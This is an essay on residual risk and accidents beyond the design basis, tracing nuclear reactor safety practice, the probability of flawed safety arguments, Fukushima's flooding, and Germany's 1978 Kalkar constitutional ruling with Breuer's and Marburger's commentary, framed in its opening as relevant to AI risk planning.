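# Residual risk and accidents beyond the design basis: the Kalkar ruling, Fukushima and AI

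## How engineers decide which accidents to design for

Reactors, dams, chemical works and oil rigs can fail in ways that harm people far from the site. Before such a facility may run, its designers and a regulator agree on a set of accidents that it must be built to survive. Some accidents always fall outside the set. Residual risk (*Restrisiko* in German) is the risk that remains, and that the law accepts, after the operator has taken all the required precautions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the term legal weight in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor. Developers of advanced AI systems, and the lawmakers who oversee them, now have to make the same kind of choice about what to plan for. Nuclear engineers have argued about this choice since the 1940s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

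A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds (an emergency stop is called a "scram"), but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, so water has to keep flowing past the fuel long after shutdown. If the water stops, the fuel overheats until it melts or breaks up, which is called core damage. Most reactor safety work aims to prevent core damage or, if it happens, to keep the radioactive material inside the building.

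The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines a plant's design basis as the conditions and events that its designers explicitly took into account, by established criteria, so that the plant can withstand them and stay within authorised limits. In practice, this is a set of events and loads, such as a pipe break, an earthquake of a given strength or a flood of a given height, that the rules require the plant to withstand without a serious release of radioactivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* adds that the equipment that public health and safety depend on must come through intact.

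A beyond-design-basis accident is more severe than the design-basis accidents, or different from them. The IAEA defines the term by severity alone. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* instead defines it as accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were judged "too unlikely". This implies that somebody assessed every such sequence, which is not always true. Analysts study some of these accidents to learn what a design can withstand, and newer rules require designers to provide for some of them as "design extension conditions".

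Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The IAEA counts five. The first keeps the plant in normal operation, and the second corrects deviations before they grow into accidents. The third consists of the safety systems, which are meant to prevent core damage in design-basis accidents. The fourth limits an accident that the safety systems have failed to stop, for instance by keeping a molten core inside the containment, the heavy sealed structure around the reactor. The fifth reduces the harm to people after a large release of radioactive material. The design basis ends at the third layer, so the last two are there in case the design basis turns out to be wrong.

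### From the worst plausible mishap to a fixed list

Early reactor builders had no accident record to learn from. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the Reactor Safeguard Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), formed in 1947, recalled that its members could learn from trial and error only on paper, since a real mistake might have been a disaster. The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and to show that the reactor could prevent it or limit its effects. *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, a short NRC history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the term "maximum credible accident" to this procedure. The first civilian reactor, which started up on a college campus in North Carolina in 1953, went through the same procedure.

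Engineers designed reactors to withstand "credible" accidents, but nobody could quantify what "credible" meant. In 1957 a Brookhaven National Laboratory report, WASH-740, estimated that a reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment then failed. The AEC polled experts and put the probability in the range of 10^-6 (one in a million) per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

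*Reactor Site Criteria* (1960) is the frankest early account of how experts decided which accidents to design for. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee, wrote it as a letter to the AEC's chairman. The committee wanted everyone near a reactor to have a reasonably good chance of escaping serious injury in an "unlikely but credible" accident. For the most serious accident possible, which it did not normally consider credible, it asked only that the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic".

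The committee used a standard hypothetical accident to compare sites. In it, nearly all of the noble gases in the core, 1% of the non-volatile fission products and a share of other elements escape into the outermost building, which then leaks at the rate its designers had specified and confirmed. The committee called the accident "an arbitrary artifact subject to change" and its reasoning about the size of the release "admittedly loose". It also advised the AEC to keep such numbers out of federal regulations, because nobody could prove them by experiment and an applicant who had met an official number might stop watching for dangers that the number did not cover.

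The worst credible accident changed as reactor designs changed. At first, the main concern was a runaway chain reaction. Commercial plants then limited how fast the chain reaction could speed up, and in the 1960s, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the period, the main concern became loss of coolant through a broken pipe. Mounfield, who wrote on the siting of nuclear plants, notes that the "maximum credible accident" also varied with the type of reactor, and that the industry commonly used that term until Chernobyl.

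One worst case cannot test every part of a plant, so regulators came to use a list of accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives typical entries: a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, the ejection or drop of a control rod, and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that drives water through the core. For each accident, the plant must stay within set limits, such as on fuel temperature. Analysts assume that the accident happens, without estimating how likely it is, and that one component of the safety systems also fails (the "single-failure criterion"). They then use cautious inputs to show that the plant stays within the limits. Engineers call this approach deterministic. The AEC's draft design criteria grew from about two dozen in 1965 to 70 by 1967, when the single-failure criterion, earlier applied to shutdown systems, also covered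 electric power and cooling.

Engineers have to limit which accidents they design for because they can always describe a worse one, with a stronger earthquake or one more stuck valve. No design can protect against an accident in which every barrier fails, since any added barrier would, by assumption, fail too. Money usually limits the protection engineers can add well before they run out of accidents to imagine.

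In 1966, while the AEC was reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts realised that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the molten mass would carry on to China. Until then, engineers had counted on the containment to hold in every case. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that they now had to argue that a severe accident was possible, but so improbable that people should still regard reactors as safe. Engineers kept the fixed list of accidents to design for, but it now depended on a claim about probability that had to be defended.

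### Three ways to leave a scenario out

Engineers can leave an accident scenario out of the design basis because its calculated frequency is below a cutoff, because a rule or convention excludes it, or because nobody has examined it.

Calculation looks like the most rigorous way to set a cutoff. The IAEA has a formula for screening events at a site. It takes the annual probability of an unacceptable release that the regulator is willing to ignore and divides it by the chance that the event, if it happens, would cause such a release. Suppose the regulator ignores anything below 10^-7 a year, and engineers estimate that at most one crash in ten of some type of aircraft would cause a release. Then the designers may leave out crashes of that type if they happen less often than 10^-6 a year. The inputs are harder to establish than the division is to do, and some cutoffs were not calculated at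 all. The AEC left its gravest category, "Class 9" accidents, out of environmental impact statements because it put their probability at 10^-8 and therefore considered them not credible. According to Wellock, the figure was a judgement, and the Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC for something better.

Rules and conventions also exclude accidents, but less openly. Under the single-failure criterion, designers do not have to plan for two unrelated failures in the safety systems at once, however likely that is. The standard accident of 1960 was defined on the assumption that the outermost building would hold. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had engineering reasons for this, based on how steel tears at different temperatures, and described itself as "more confident, but not certain". A rule can also rely on a probability calculation. The US design criteria in *10 CFR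 50 App A* allow a plant to leave certain effects of pipe ruptures out of its design basis if analyses that the regulator has approved show the probability of rupture to be "extremely low", though the passage gives no figure for this.

Some accidents have not been studied at all. In the 1960s debate, General Electric, which built reactors and had an interest in looser containment rules, argued that the AEC's list of large accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Wellock calls this argument prescient. Such accidents go unstudied partly because the research is expensive. When the AEC first agreed to a study of accident probabilities in 1971, it planned on a few staff and about $200,000. The resulting study, WASH-1400, came out in 1975 and took nearly 60 experts and several million dollars.

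Excluding an accident by rule can also leave experts ignorant of it, because they have less reason to study it. After the China syndrome debate, an AEC task force endorsed the industry's solution of making emergency cooling so redundant that a core meltdown was no longer credible. The AEC then moved research money from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. An industry association thought research on extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

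### What one in 10,000 a year means

For natural hazards the usual measure is the exceedance frequency: how often per year engineers expect a hazard, such as the height of a flood, to go past a given level. If the frequency is f and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a flood has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year at a plant, the chance that the plant runs for 40 years without one is 0.9999^40, or about 0.996. The plant therefore has roughly a 0.4% chance of such a flood in its lifetime. With 400 such sites, far enough apart for their floods to be independent, there are 16,000 site-years of operation, and the chance of no flood at any site is 0.9999^16,000, or about 0.2. The chance of at least one flood is therefore about 80%, and the expected number is 1.6.

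The owner of a single plant can be right to call a flood above the design level remote, while an international body is right to expect one somewhere among many plants. The calculation covers only floods, and earthquakes, fires and storms each have their own frequency. It also assumes that plants flood independently, which is doubtful because one tsunami can hit several plants on the same coast. This link lowers the chance that at least one plant floods, but it means that several may flood at once. A flood above the design level does not always cause an accident, because the outcome depends on the plant's remaining safety margin.

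A figure like 1 in 10,000 a year rarely comes from counting past events. A century of tide-gauge readings has only about a 1% chance of containing the 10,000-year flood. If the readings show no flood above some height, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true frequency is below about 3 divided by the number of years, which for a century is 3 in 100 a year. Showing in the same way that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years of records. Engineers therefore fit a curve to the recorded floods and extend it far beyond the data, or they search old chronicles and sediments for evidence of floods that came before the instruments. Two curves can fit the same hundred years of data about equally well and still give very different frequencies for the rarest floods.

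The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*, written after the 2011 Fukushima accident, reported that American plants are designed against the most severe natural events known or estimated to have occurred in the last 10,000 years. It concluded that a flood as far beyond the design basis as Fukushima's should not happen in the United States. That conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. Even if they were all right, 60 sites running for 40 years would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one flood above a site's 10,000-year level, though this calculation does not show how far above.

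Short records also limit estimates of machine failures. Around 1970, AEC staff adopted an informal goal of 10^-6 per reactor-year for a major accident, with 10^-7 for any single scenario. Wellock remarks that such goals were impossible to verify and that it would take generations of operating experience to establish the smaller figure with confidence. The same rule of thumb implies a far longer time, about 30 million reactor-years without the event, or 75,000 years with 400 reactors running.

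### Cliff edges and shared failures

How much it matters that a load exceeds the design basis depends on how the plant behaves just beyond that limit. For some loads, plants have a safety margin. *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Epstein, 2011) reports that when an earthquake struck Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, the ground shook 200% to 300% harder than the design basis, but safety systems suffered no major damage. Epstein, a risk analyst, warns against taking comfort from this because he believes that the absence of accidents depends largely on luck and that a near miss is not evidence of safety.

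Slightly exceeding the design basis can do more harm in a flood than in an earthquake. The IAEA defines a cliff-edge effect as an abrupt change to a severely abnormal plant condition after a small deviation in some parameter. For example, water just below a doorway does no damage, but if it rises slightly higher it runs into the basement. According to figures compiled by the American Nuclear Society, the tsunami of March 2011 reached about 13 metres at the Onagawa plant, where the ground level was 13.8 metres. At Fukushima Daiichi it reached 14 to 15 metres, and the ground at the four worst-hit units was at 10 metres. The waves differed by only a metre or two, but Onagawa's main buildings stood just above the water, while the sea came in 4 or 5 metres deep at Fukushima. The earthquake had also exceeded Fukushima's design basis, by up to about 25% in places, yet the safety systems kept working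 for about an hour, until the tsunami arrived.

The flood did so much damage because it reached the spare equipment too. Diesel generators and electrical switchgear stood in the basements, and the seawater pumps stood outside. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that the designers had counted as independent. Such failures limit how much spare equipment can help. Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in a million times, and three will all fail once in a billion. But if 5% of a pump's failures have a cause that disables all the pumps together, such as a flood, a fire or a batch of bad relays, the whole set fails about once in 20,000 times, and a third pump hardly helps.

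American regulators argued over this from 1969. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safeguards committee, pointed out that ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, happen at a nuclear plant every year or so, and that each one requires the control rods to shut the reactor down. He estimated that the rods would fail to do so about once in a thousand demands. With 1,000 reactors, that meant about one failed shutdown a year. His estimate allowed for a single fault disabling several components at once, as had already happened to the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

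All four American reactor makers replied that the event was not credible. General Electric put its probability below 2.4 × 10^-15, about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the probability at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The estimates of the vendor and the regulator's own staff for the same kind of reactor differed by a factor of several hundred billion. The dispute remained unresolved for the next 15 years.

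### When the safety argument is wrong

What should a regulator make of a figure like 2.4 × 10^-15? The usual complaint is that the inputs were poor. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general one, which would hold even if the inputs had looked excellent. A safety analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the safety argument is sound". The analyst has estimated P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The public wants to know P(X), and the two are related by

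P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The second term is the chance that the argument has a flaw, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose a report calculates the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, or 10^-9. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it has one, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

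Past a certain point, therefore, lowering the probability calculated in the report does not change the total. If the calculated probability had been 10^-15, the total would still be one in a million. The same is true for General Electric's figure. Assuming a 99.9% chance that the company's analysis was right, and using the AEC staff's figure of one in 1,000 if it was wrong, the total is again about 10^-6, some 400 million times what the company claimed.

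If anything, 1 in 1,000 looks like a low guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were examined as closely as the top ones, and retraction catches only some errors. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. These are loose proxies for a reactor study or a physics paper, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may do better, but serious errors happen there too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, who knew the stakes were high, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because their model of the reactions left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen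 died.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. The analysis relied on the observation that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, but observers can only exist where their planet has survived, so their own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed this and repaired the argument. Their estimate was even lower, under 10^-12 per year.

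The German Constitutional Court later also had to consider the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One physicist put the odds of the collider producing a disastrous black hole at below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such an estimate is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is much larger than the estimate itself.

For ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument might as easily have overstated the danger as understated it. But a figure of 10^-9 can be too high by at most 10^-9 and too low by far more, so averaging over the possible errors raises it. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They argue that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel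 out. They also apply the same doubt to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take the report's 10^-9 at face value, the remaining 10% still raises the estimate to about 10^-7.

A harder objection to answer is that both of the added inputs are guesses. The paper says that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available, and that for P(X|not A) "we really have very little idea". The result depends heavily on these inputs, so someone who wants a high or low answer can easily choose values that produce it. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 10, the total is 10^-4. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is instead 1 in a million, the total is 2 × 10^-9, barely different from the report's figure.

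One defence of using guessed probabilities is that risk management has never had anything better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when a decision cannot wait and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. This answers the objection that guesses are inadmissible, but it does not help anyone choose between 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-9.

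The formula is more useful for assigning the burden of proof than for producing a number. Anyone who wants others to accept 10^-9 from a single argument, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, has to defend the claim that the chance of disaster would still be about one in a million if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues applied the formula this way to the CERN collider. They set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, counted the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths, and allowed only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15% to stay within the limit, and they saw no argument in the report for a figure that low.

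Adding an argument that does not depend on the first does shrink the second term. The CERN safety case had three arguments. The first was that any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that if that was wrong too, dense stars that have survived the same bombardment put a limit on how fast a black hole could grow. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. This is defence in depth applied to reasoning, and it has the same weakness as redundant pumps, because arguments that share a theory, a data set or a group of authors can all fail together.

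## The Kalkar decision of 1978

A licensing authority must approve or reject a plant even when nobody can defend a figure for its worst accident. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) had to decide how much uncertainty the law may leave in such a licence. The case concerned the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar on the Rhine. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978) is a Taiwanese translation of the complete order. Donald Kommers's abridged English version, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), omits the passage on practical reason, which matters most for residual risk.

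### A farmer sues over a fast breeder

Most power reactors use water to carry heat away and to slow down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A fast breeder runs on fast neutrons, so it uses liquid sodium, which carries heat well and hardly slows the neutrons. The core of the SNR-300 was to hold a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides, surrounded by a "breeding zone" of uranium-238. Uranium-238 does not split easily, but when it absorbs neutrons it turns into plutonium, which can serve as fuel. Supporters hoped that such reactors would end Germany's dependence on scarce natural uranium. The SNR-300 was a prototype with a planned gross output of 327 megawatts, according to the European Nuclear Society's entry *SNR-300*.

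In a fast reactor's worst accident, the fuel melts and collects in a more compact shape, and the chain reaction can speed up and release enough energy to blow the core apart. Engineers call this a core disruptive accident. The fuel in a water-cooled reactor may also melt if the reactor loses its water, but the chain reaction dies down because, unlike a fast reactor's, it depends on water to slow the neutrons.

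Two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial permit on 18 December 1972. It approved the site and the main features of the design, subject to conditions. In February 1973 a farmer who lived a kilometre from the site sued to have the permit revoked. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his case that October, and he appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster.

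On 18 August 1977 the Münster court suspended the appeal and asked the Constitutional Court whether section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders. Under section 7, the authorities may license a nuclear plant only if, among other conditions, the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that the "state of science and technology" requires. An English summary, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), gives three grounds for the referral: the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law.

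The Münster judges worried more about a commitment to plutonium than about an explosion. The first core would need plutonium extracted by reprocessing spent fuel from ordinary reactors. If reprocessing later became impossible, for instance in a political or economic emergency, the country might have to store large amounts of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,390 years, and every later generation would have to know how to look after it. The judges thought only parliament could take responsibility for this, and that the existing law merely let officials react to developments parliament no longer controlled.

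The farmer argued that nobody could rule out an explosion that released the reactor's radioactivity, and that it would be a national disaster. He estimated that inhaled plutonium would cause some 40,000 lung cancers, as well as bone cancers and genetic damage, and he expected large areas to be uninhabitable for a long time. He also complained that section 7 left open whether the necessary precautions depended on an accident's likelihood or its severity, so officials rather than parliament were deciding how far to protect people's lives.

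Part of the operator's reply was that stopping would be expensive. About 1.2 billion marks had already been spent on the reactor. Finishing it by the end of 1983 would take another 1.7 billion, of which Germany would pay 1.11 billion, whereas abandoning it would cost Germany up to 2 billion. Delay would cost 10 to 15 million marks a month. The operator had an interest in finishing the plant, but its figures show what acting on the farmer's warning would have cost.

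According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/1940*, a parliamentary paper, cabinet decisions of November and December 1977 led the federal government to examine an amendment while the ruling was pending. The amendment would list the permitted types of reactor and restrict breeders. The government wanted to end the legal uncertainty at Kalkar while keeping the breeder option open.

### Parliament decides, and the law stays open

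The Second Senate, one of the court's two panels of judges, upheld section 7 unanimously on 8 August 1978. The judges first held that parliament does not take priority in every important question, because the constitution gives some far-reaching decisions to the government and other bodies. In Kommers's English version, they conclude that parliament does take priority, but this is apparently a mistake, since the preceding sentences argue against it.

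Parliament must nevertheless make the essential decisions itself wherever basic rights are at stake. The judges held that the choice for or against nuclear power is such a decision because it deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. They found that parliament had made this choice in the Atomic Energy Act and that the choice included breeder reactors. The Act lists plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel, and the explanatory notes to the bill mention reactors that produce it.

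The Bundesverfassungsgericht did not think parliament also had to state in the Act that it accepted the dangers of plutonium. Nobody would call the road traffic laws unconstitutional for not stating that parliament accepts the risks of traffic. Parliament bears political responsibility for the consequences of its decisions whether or not it lists them.

The judges then considered whether "the state of science and technology" was too vague to guide officials, and compared it with two other phrases used in German safety laws. When a law refers to the "generally recognised rules of technology", officials need only find out what most practitioners do. This standard is easy to apply but lags behind new knowledge. The "state of technology" can include methods that are not in general use, so officials have to join in the experts' disputes about what is necessary and feasible.

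"The state of science and technology" is the strictest standard. The authority must require whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and it must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet provide them.

The judges thought fixed safety figures in the statute would have been a step backwards for safety. Research keeps changing what counts as a risk, and officials can adjust their requirements faster than parliament can amend a law. The court called this continual adjustment "dynamic protection of basic rights". The American safeguards committee had made a related argument in 1960, when it advised against putting its release figures into federal regulations.

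With open wording, however, somebody still has to supply the numbers. Peter Marburger, a law professor at Trier, gives the example of an engineer who has to check whether a concrete ceiling will bear its load. The engineer learns little from hearing that the ceiling must meet recognised rules, and needs to know its thickness, the concrete mix and the layout of the steel. Marburger explains in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) that such figures come mostly from expert committees and private standards bodies, and usually do not bind the courts. Critics at the time complained that this left authorities and judges to draw the line between legal and illegal risk without the knowledge to do so.

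According to Marburger, an outsider's findings in principle count as "science" as much as the majority view does, but only if experiments have tested them and they are reasonably secure against refutation. An untested theory does not oblige anybody to act. This keeps speculation out of licensing, but it could also exclude an early warning for which evidence is still being gathered. The order is less strict than Marburger. It requires the authority to consider all the scientific and technical knowledge that experts can reasonably defend, and not to judge it arbitrarily.

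### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The Act does not set a maximum acceptable probability of an accident. The judges derived from its purpose of protecting people that the probability must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower it must be. German lawyers call this the *je-desto-Formel* ("the more, the less" formula), which they first developed for police law.

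The order does not turn the scale into mathematics, but Marburger defines technical risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its extent. On that definition, holding the risk constant means that the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the harm:

p ≤ k / C

Here p is the yearly probability of the accident, C is the number of people it would harm and k is the acceptable number of people harmed per year on average. Suppose an authority accepts a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that harms one person, so that k is 0.001. For an accident that gives 40,000 people cancer, the farmer's figure, the probability would have to stay below 2.5 × 10^-8, or one in 40 million a year. Nobody can check such a figure against experience, so its reliability depends mostly on whether the argument behind it is sound, as Ord and colleagues showed for safety reports in general. The standard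 of "as low as possible" may require an even lower probability.

The last part of the order concerns the duty to protect, which is the state's constitutional duty to shield life and health from harm, including harm by private parties. The judges held that a statute can breach this duty before anybody gets hurt. Whether parliament has to act depends on the kind, nearness and size of the danger, the importance of what is at stake and the rules already in force. Because the consequences of a nuclear accident are so grave, even a small probability of one is enough to trigger the duty.

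Such a probability can only be estimated. Lawmakers estimate future damage largely from how often similar events have happened before, and where there is too little experience, they have to rely on simulations. New experience can correct either kind of estimate, so human knowledge always represents, in the court's words, "the latest state of unrefuted possible error". A rule that required absolute certainty that no danger could arise would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every licence for technology.

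The judges therefore settled for assessments based on practical reason. An authority may grant a licence only if, given the state of science and technology, such damage appears "practically excluded". "Uncertainties beyond this threshold of practical reason are inescapable," the court wrote, and all citizens must bear them as "socially adequate burdens". German lawyers use "socially adequate" for things that are a normal part of life in a society.

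*Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer by the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, quotes this passage to argue that Germany may not ban nuclear power arbitrarily. The passage gives little support for that, because it concerns what the state may permit, and the order leaves the basic choice for or against nuclear power to parliament.

### What the order does not permit

The order allows residual risk but no residual damage (*Restschaden*). An authority may license a plant that might injure people in some very unlikely accident. It must refuse a license if building or operating the plant will injure people in a way that violates their basic rights, however slight the injury. The licensing section of the Atomic Energy Act does not permit such injuries. A law that permitted them would restrict a basic right, and the constitution requires such a law to name the right it restricts, which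 the licensing section does not do.

Marburger writes that any safety standard short of absolute safety accepts the "statistically certain" accidental death of a large number of people. He means technology as a whole, including cars and factories, and he thinks that admitting this openly would make the public debate more rational. The court's distinction holds for a single licence but weakens as the number of licences grows, just as a flood that is unlikely at any one plant is likely to happen at one or more of 400. An authority could call an accident practically excluded at each plant while the public still faces a real chance of one somewhere.

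Under the order, parliament may also be constitutionally obliged to reconsider an earlier decision if unforeseen developments undermine its basis. All state bodies must make every effort to recognise dangers early and to counter them by constitutional means. In 1978 the judges saw no breach of these duties, partly because Kalkar was only a prototype. The government had said that it would not decide on the large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. The core would hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium. Operators would unload about a third of it each year, about as much as two large light-water reactors of the kind already running at Biblis discharged.

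It is doubtful how far citizens can enforce this duty. Ernst Benda, the court's president, who had not sat on the Kalkar case, discussed this in the opening lecture of Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981). He reported that the court's other panel had recently considered a complaint by people living near Düsseldorf airport that parliament had failed to protect them from aircraft noise. The judges accepted that a complaint against such inaction was possible in an extreme case, but the residents lost. Benda also mentioned the court's strict conditions for such complaints. In the Kalkar order, the judges left it mainly to parliament and the government to assess whether new dangers were emerging, because they saw no legal standard by which a court could do so.

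Even if an applicant meets every condition in section 7, the authority may refuse the licence when special and unforeseen circumstances make this necessary. The upper house of parliament had asked for this discretion when the Act was drafted, because nuclear law was a new field. German law normally gives an applicant who meets the conditions a right to a licence, but the judges allowed an exception because nuclear plants could do so much damage and anybody's experience with them was so limited. Under the judges' understanding of residual risk, officials can therefore act on a danger that the licensing conditions do not cover.

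### Breuer's three zones

When the judges wrote "practically excluded", they cited an article that the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer had published earlier in 1978. Breuer sorts possible damage into three zones: danger, risk precaution and residual risk. Benda found the same three terms in the order and said in 1981 that most courts and legal writers had adopted them, though he doubted that each had to have different constitutional consequences.

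German police law has long held that a danger exists when events, if nobody interferes, are sufficiently likely to lead to damage. A police officer who sees a wall about to fall on a pavement can judge this from everyday experience. Everyday experience is no help with a reactor, so experts must judge instead. If the possible damage is great enough, even a remote possibility can count as a danger. In Breuer's view, the state must avert danger regardless of cost.

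Below the danger threshold, the state takes precautions against damage that is uncertain but that nobody can rule out. The probability is lower than in the case of danger, and analysts have to extrapolate it because they have too little experience to estimate it directly. Breuer lets the state weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit only in this zone. The remainder is residual risk, which according to Benda consists of damage that could result only from extremely unlikely and purely hypothetical chains of events. Citizens have no "basic right to a risk-free life", he said, but they can demand that the state keep the risk to a minimum.

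Only the lower of the scheme's two borders, between precaution and residual risk, determines what citizens have to put up with. Benda called the position of this border in nuclear law "extremely controversial". The Constitutional Court did little to settle the matter. It asked for "the best possible" defence against danger and precaution against risk together, and applied the test of practical exclusion to both.

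The zones also do not exactly match the engineers' design basis, because the legal test covers all damage, including damage from accidents outside the designers' list. An accident can therefore be beyond the design basis without being part of the residual risk. If the latest research showed such an accident to be a realistic possibility, the authority would have to require precautions against it.

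### Marburger's objection

According to Marburger, the court's words, taken literally, require endless precaution. An event is possible, however improbable, if nobody can exclude it with certainty, and an old saying among safety engineers holds that what can happen will happen at some time. Engineers can also improve almost any safety standard further if cost doesn't matter. These events and improvements lie well within human knowledge, so an authority cannot use the limits of that knowledge to decide when an operator has added enough protection.

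Marburger therefore argues that cost has to count in decisions about safety, although courts and legal writers mostly insisted that profitability must not affect them. Industrial society depends on technology, people build technical systems for economic purposes, and an economy has limited resources. If safety demands become too expensive, firms shut their plants. That can be a gain, because the risk disappears with the plant. But if the country needs what the plant makes, such as energy, excessive demands can harm the people they were meant to protect, so a fair assessment has to include the risk of doing without the technology.

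Breuer had allowed such weighing of costs only in the zone of precaution. Marburger agrees that costs must not count where a danger is clear. But danger and risk differ only in degree, and there is a grey area between the clear cases. He writes that no measurement can settle whether danger begins at a probability of 10^-5, 10^-6 or 10^-7 per plant per year, because that takes a value judgement. For 400 reactors over 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 15% at 10^-5, 1.6% at 10^-6 and 0.16% at 10^-7.

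Marburger's own test applies to the grey area. The duty to add protection ends when scientists consider the accident sufficiently improbable and the effort would be out of proportion to the extra safety. In case of doubt, safety takes priority over cost. Marburger thought the Kalkar order had to be read this way because he could not believe the judges had meant to demand unlimited precaution. Such a demand also seemed to him to violate the constitution's general principle of proportionality.

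### What can be said for the court

The judges may have appealed to the limits of knowledge for a narrower purpose than Marburger assumes. On this reading, those limits explain why the state need not guarantee absolute safety and why some residual risk must exist, but practical reason decides how much safety is enough. It can do so before knowledge runs out, just as a sensible person stops adding locks to a door long before running out of ideas for more. The order's wording only partly fits this reading, because it also traces the uncertainties beyond the threshold to the limits of human knowledge.

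The Münster court had asked whether parliament's statute was constitutional, and the Constitutional Court could answer that without deciding which accidents the SNR-300 must withstand. It left that decision to the authorities, who had the experts, and to the administrative courts. The Federal Administrative Court had suggested the same division in its statement on the case. If closer study confirmed the dangers that the Münster judges feared, and nobody could prevent them, a court could find that the necessary precautions were missing. The authority would then have to refuse the licence under the existing law.

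There are also good reasons to keep cost out of the wording. Marburger himself gives one in explaining why liability law cannot guarantee safety. He writes that where life and health are concerned, thinking purely in terms of cost always threatens to push protection too low. Another reason comes from the operator's figures for Kalkar. By the operator's account, abandoning the reactor would have cost Germany almost twice as much as finishing it, partly because so much work had already been done. If such costs could limit precaution, a builder would weaken the case for safety just by continuing construction. The judges mentioned the roughly three billion marks that parliament had approved for breeder development, but only as evidence that parliament stood by its decision.

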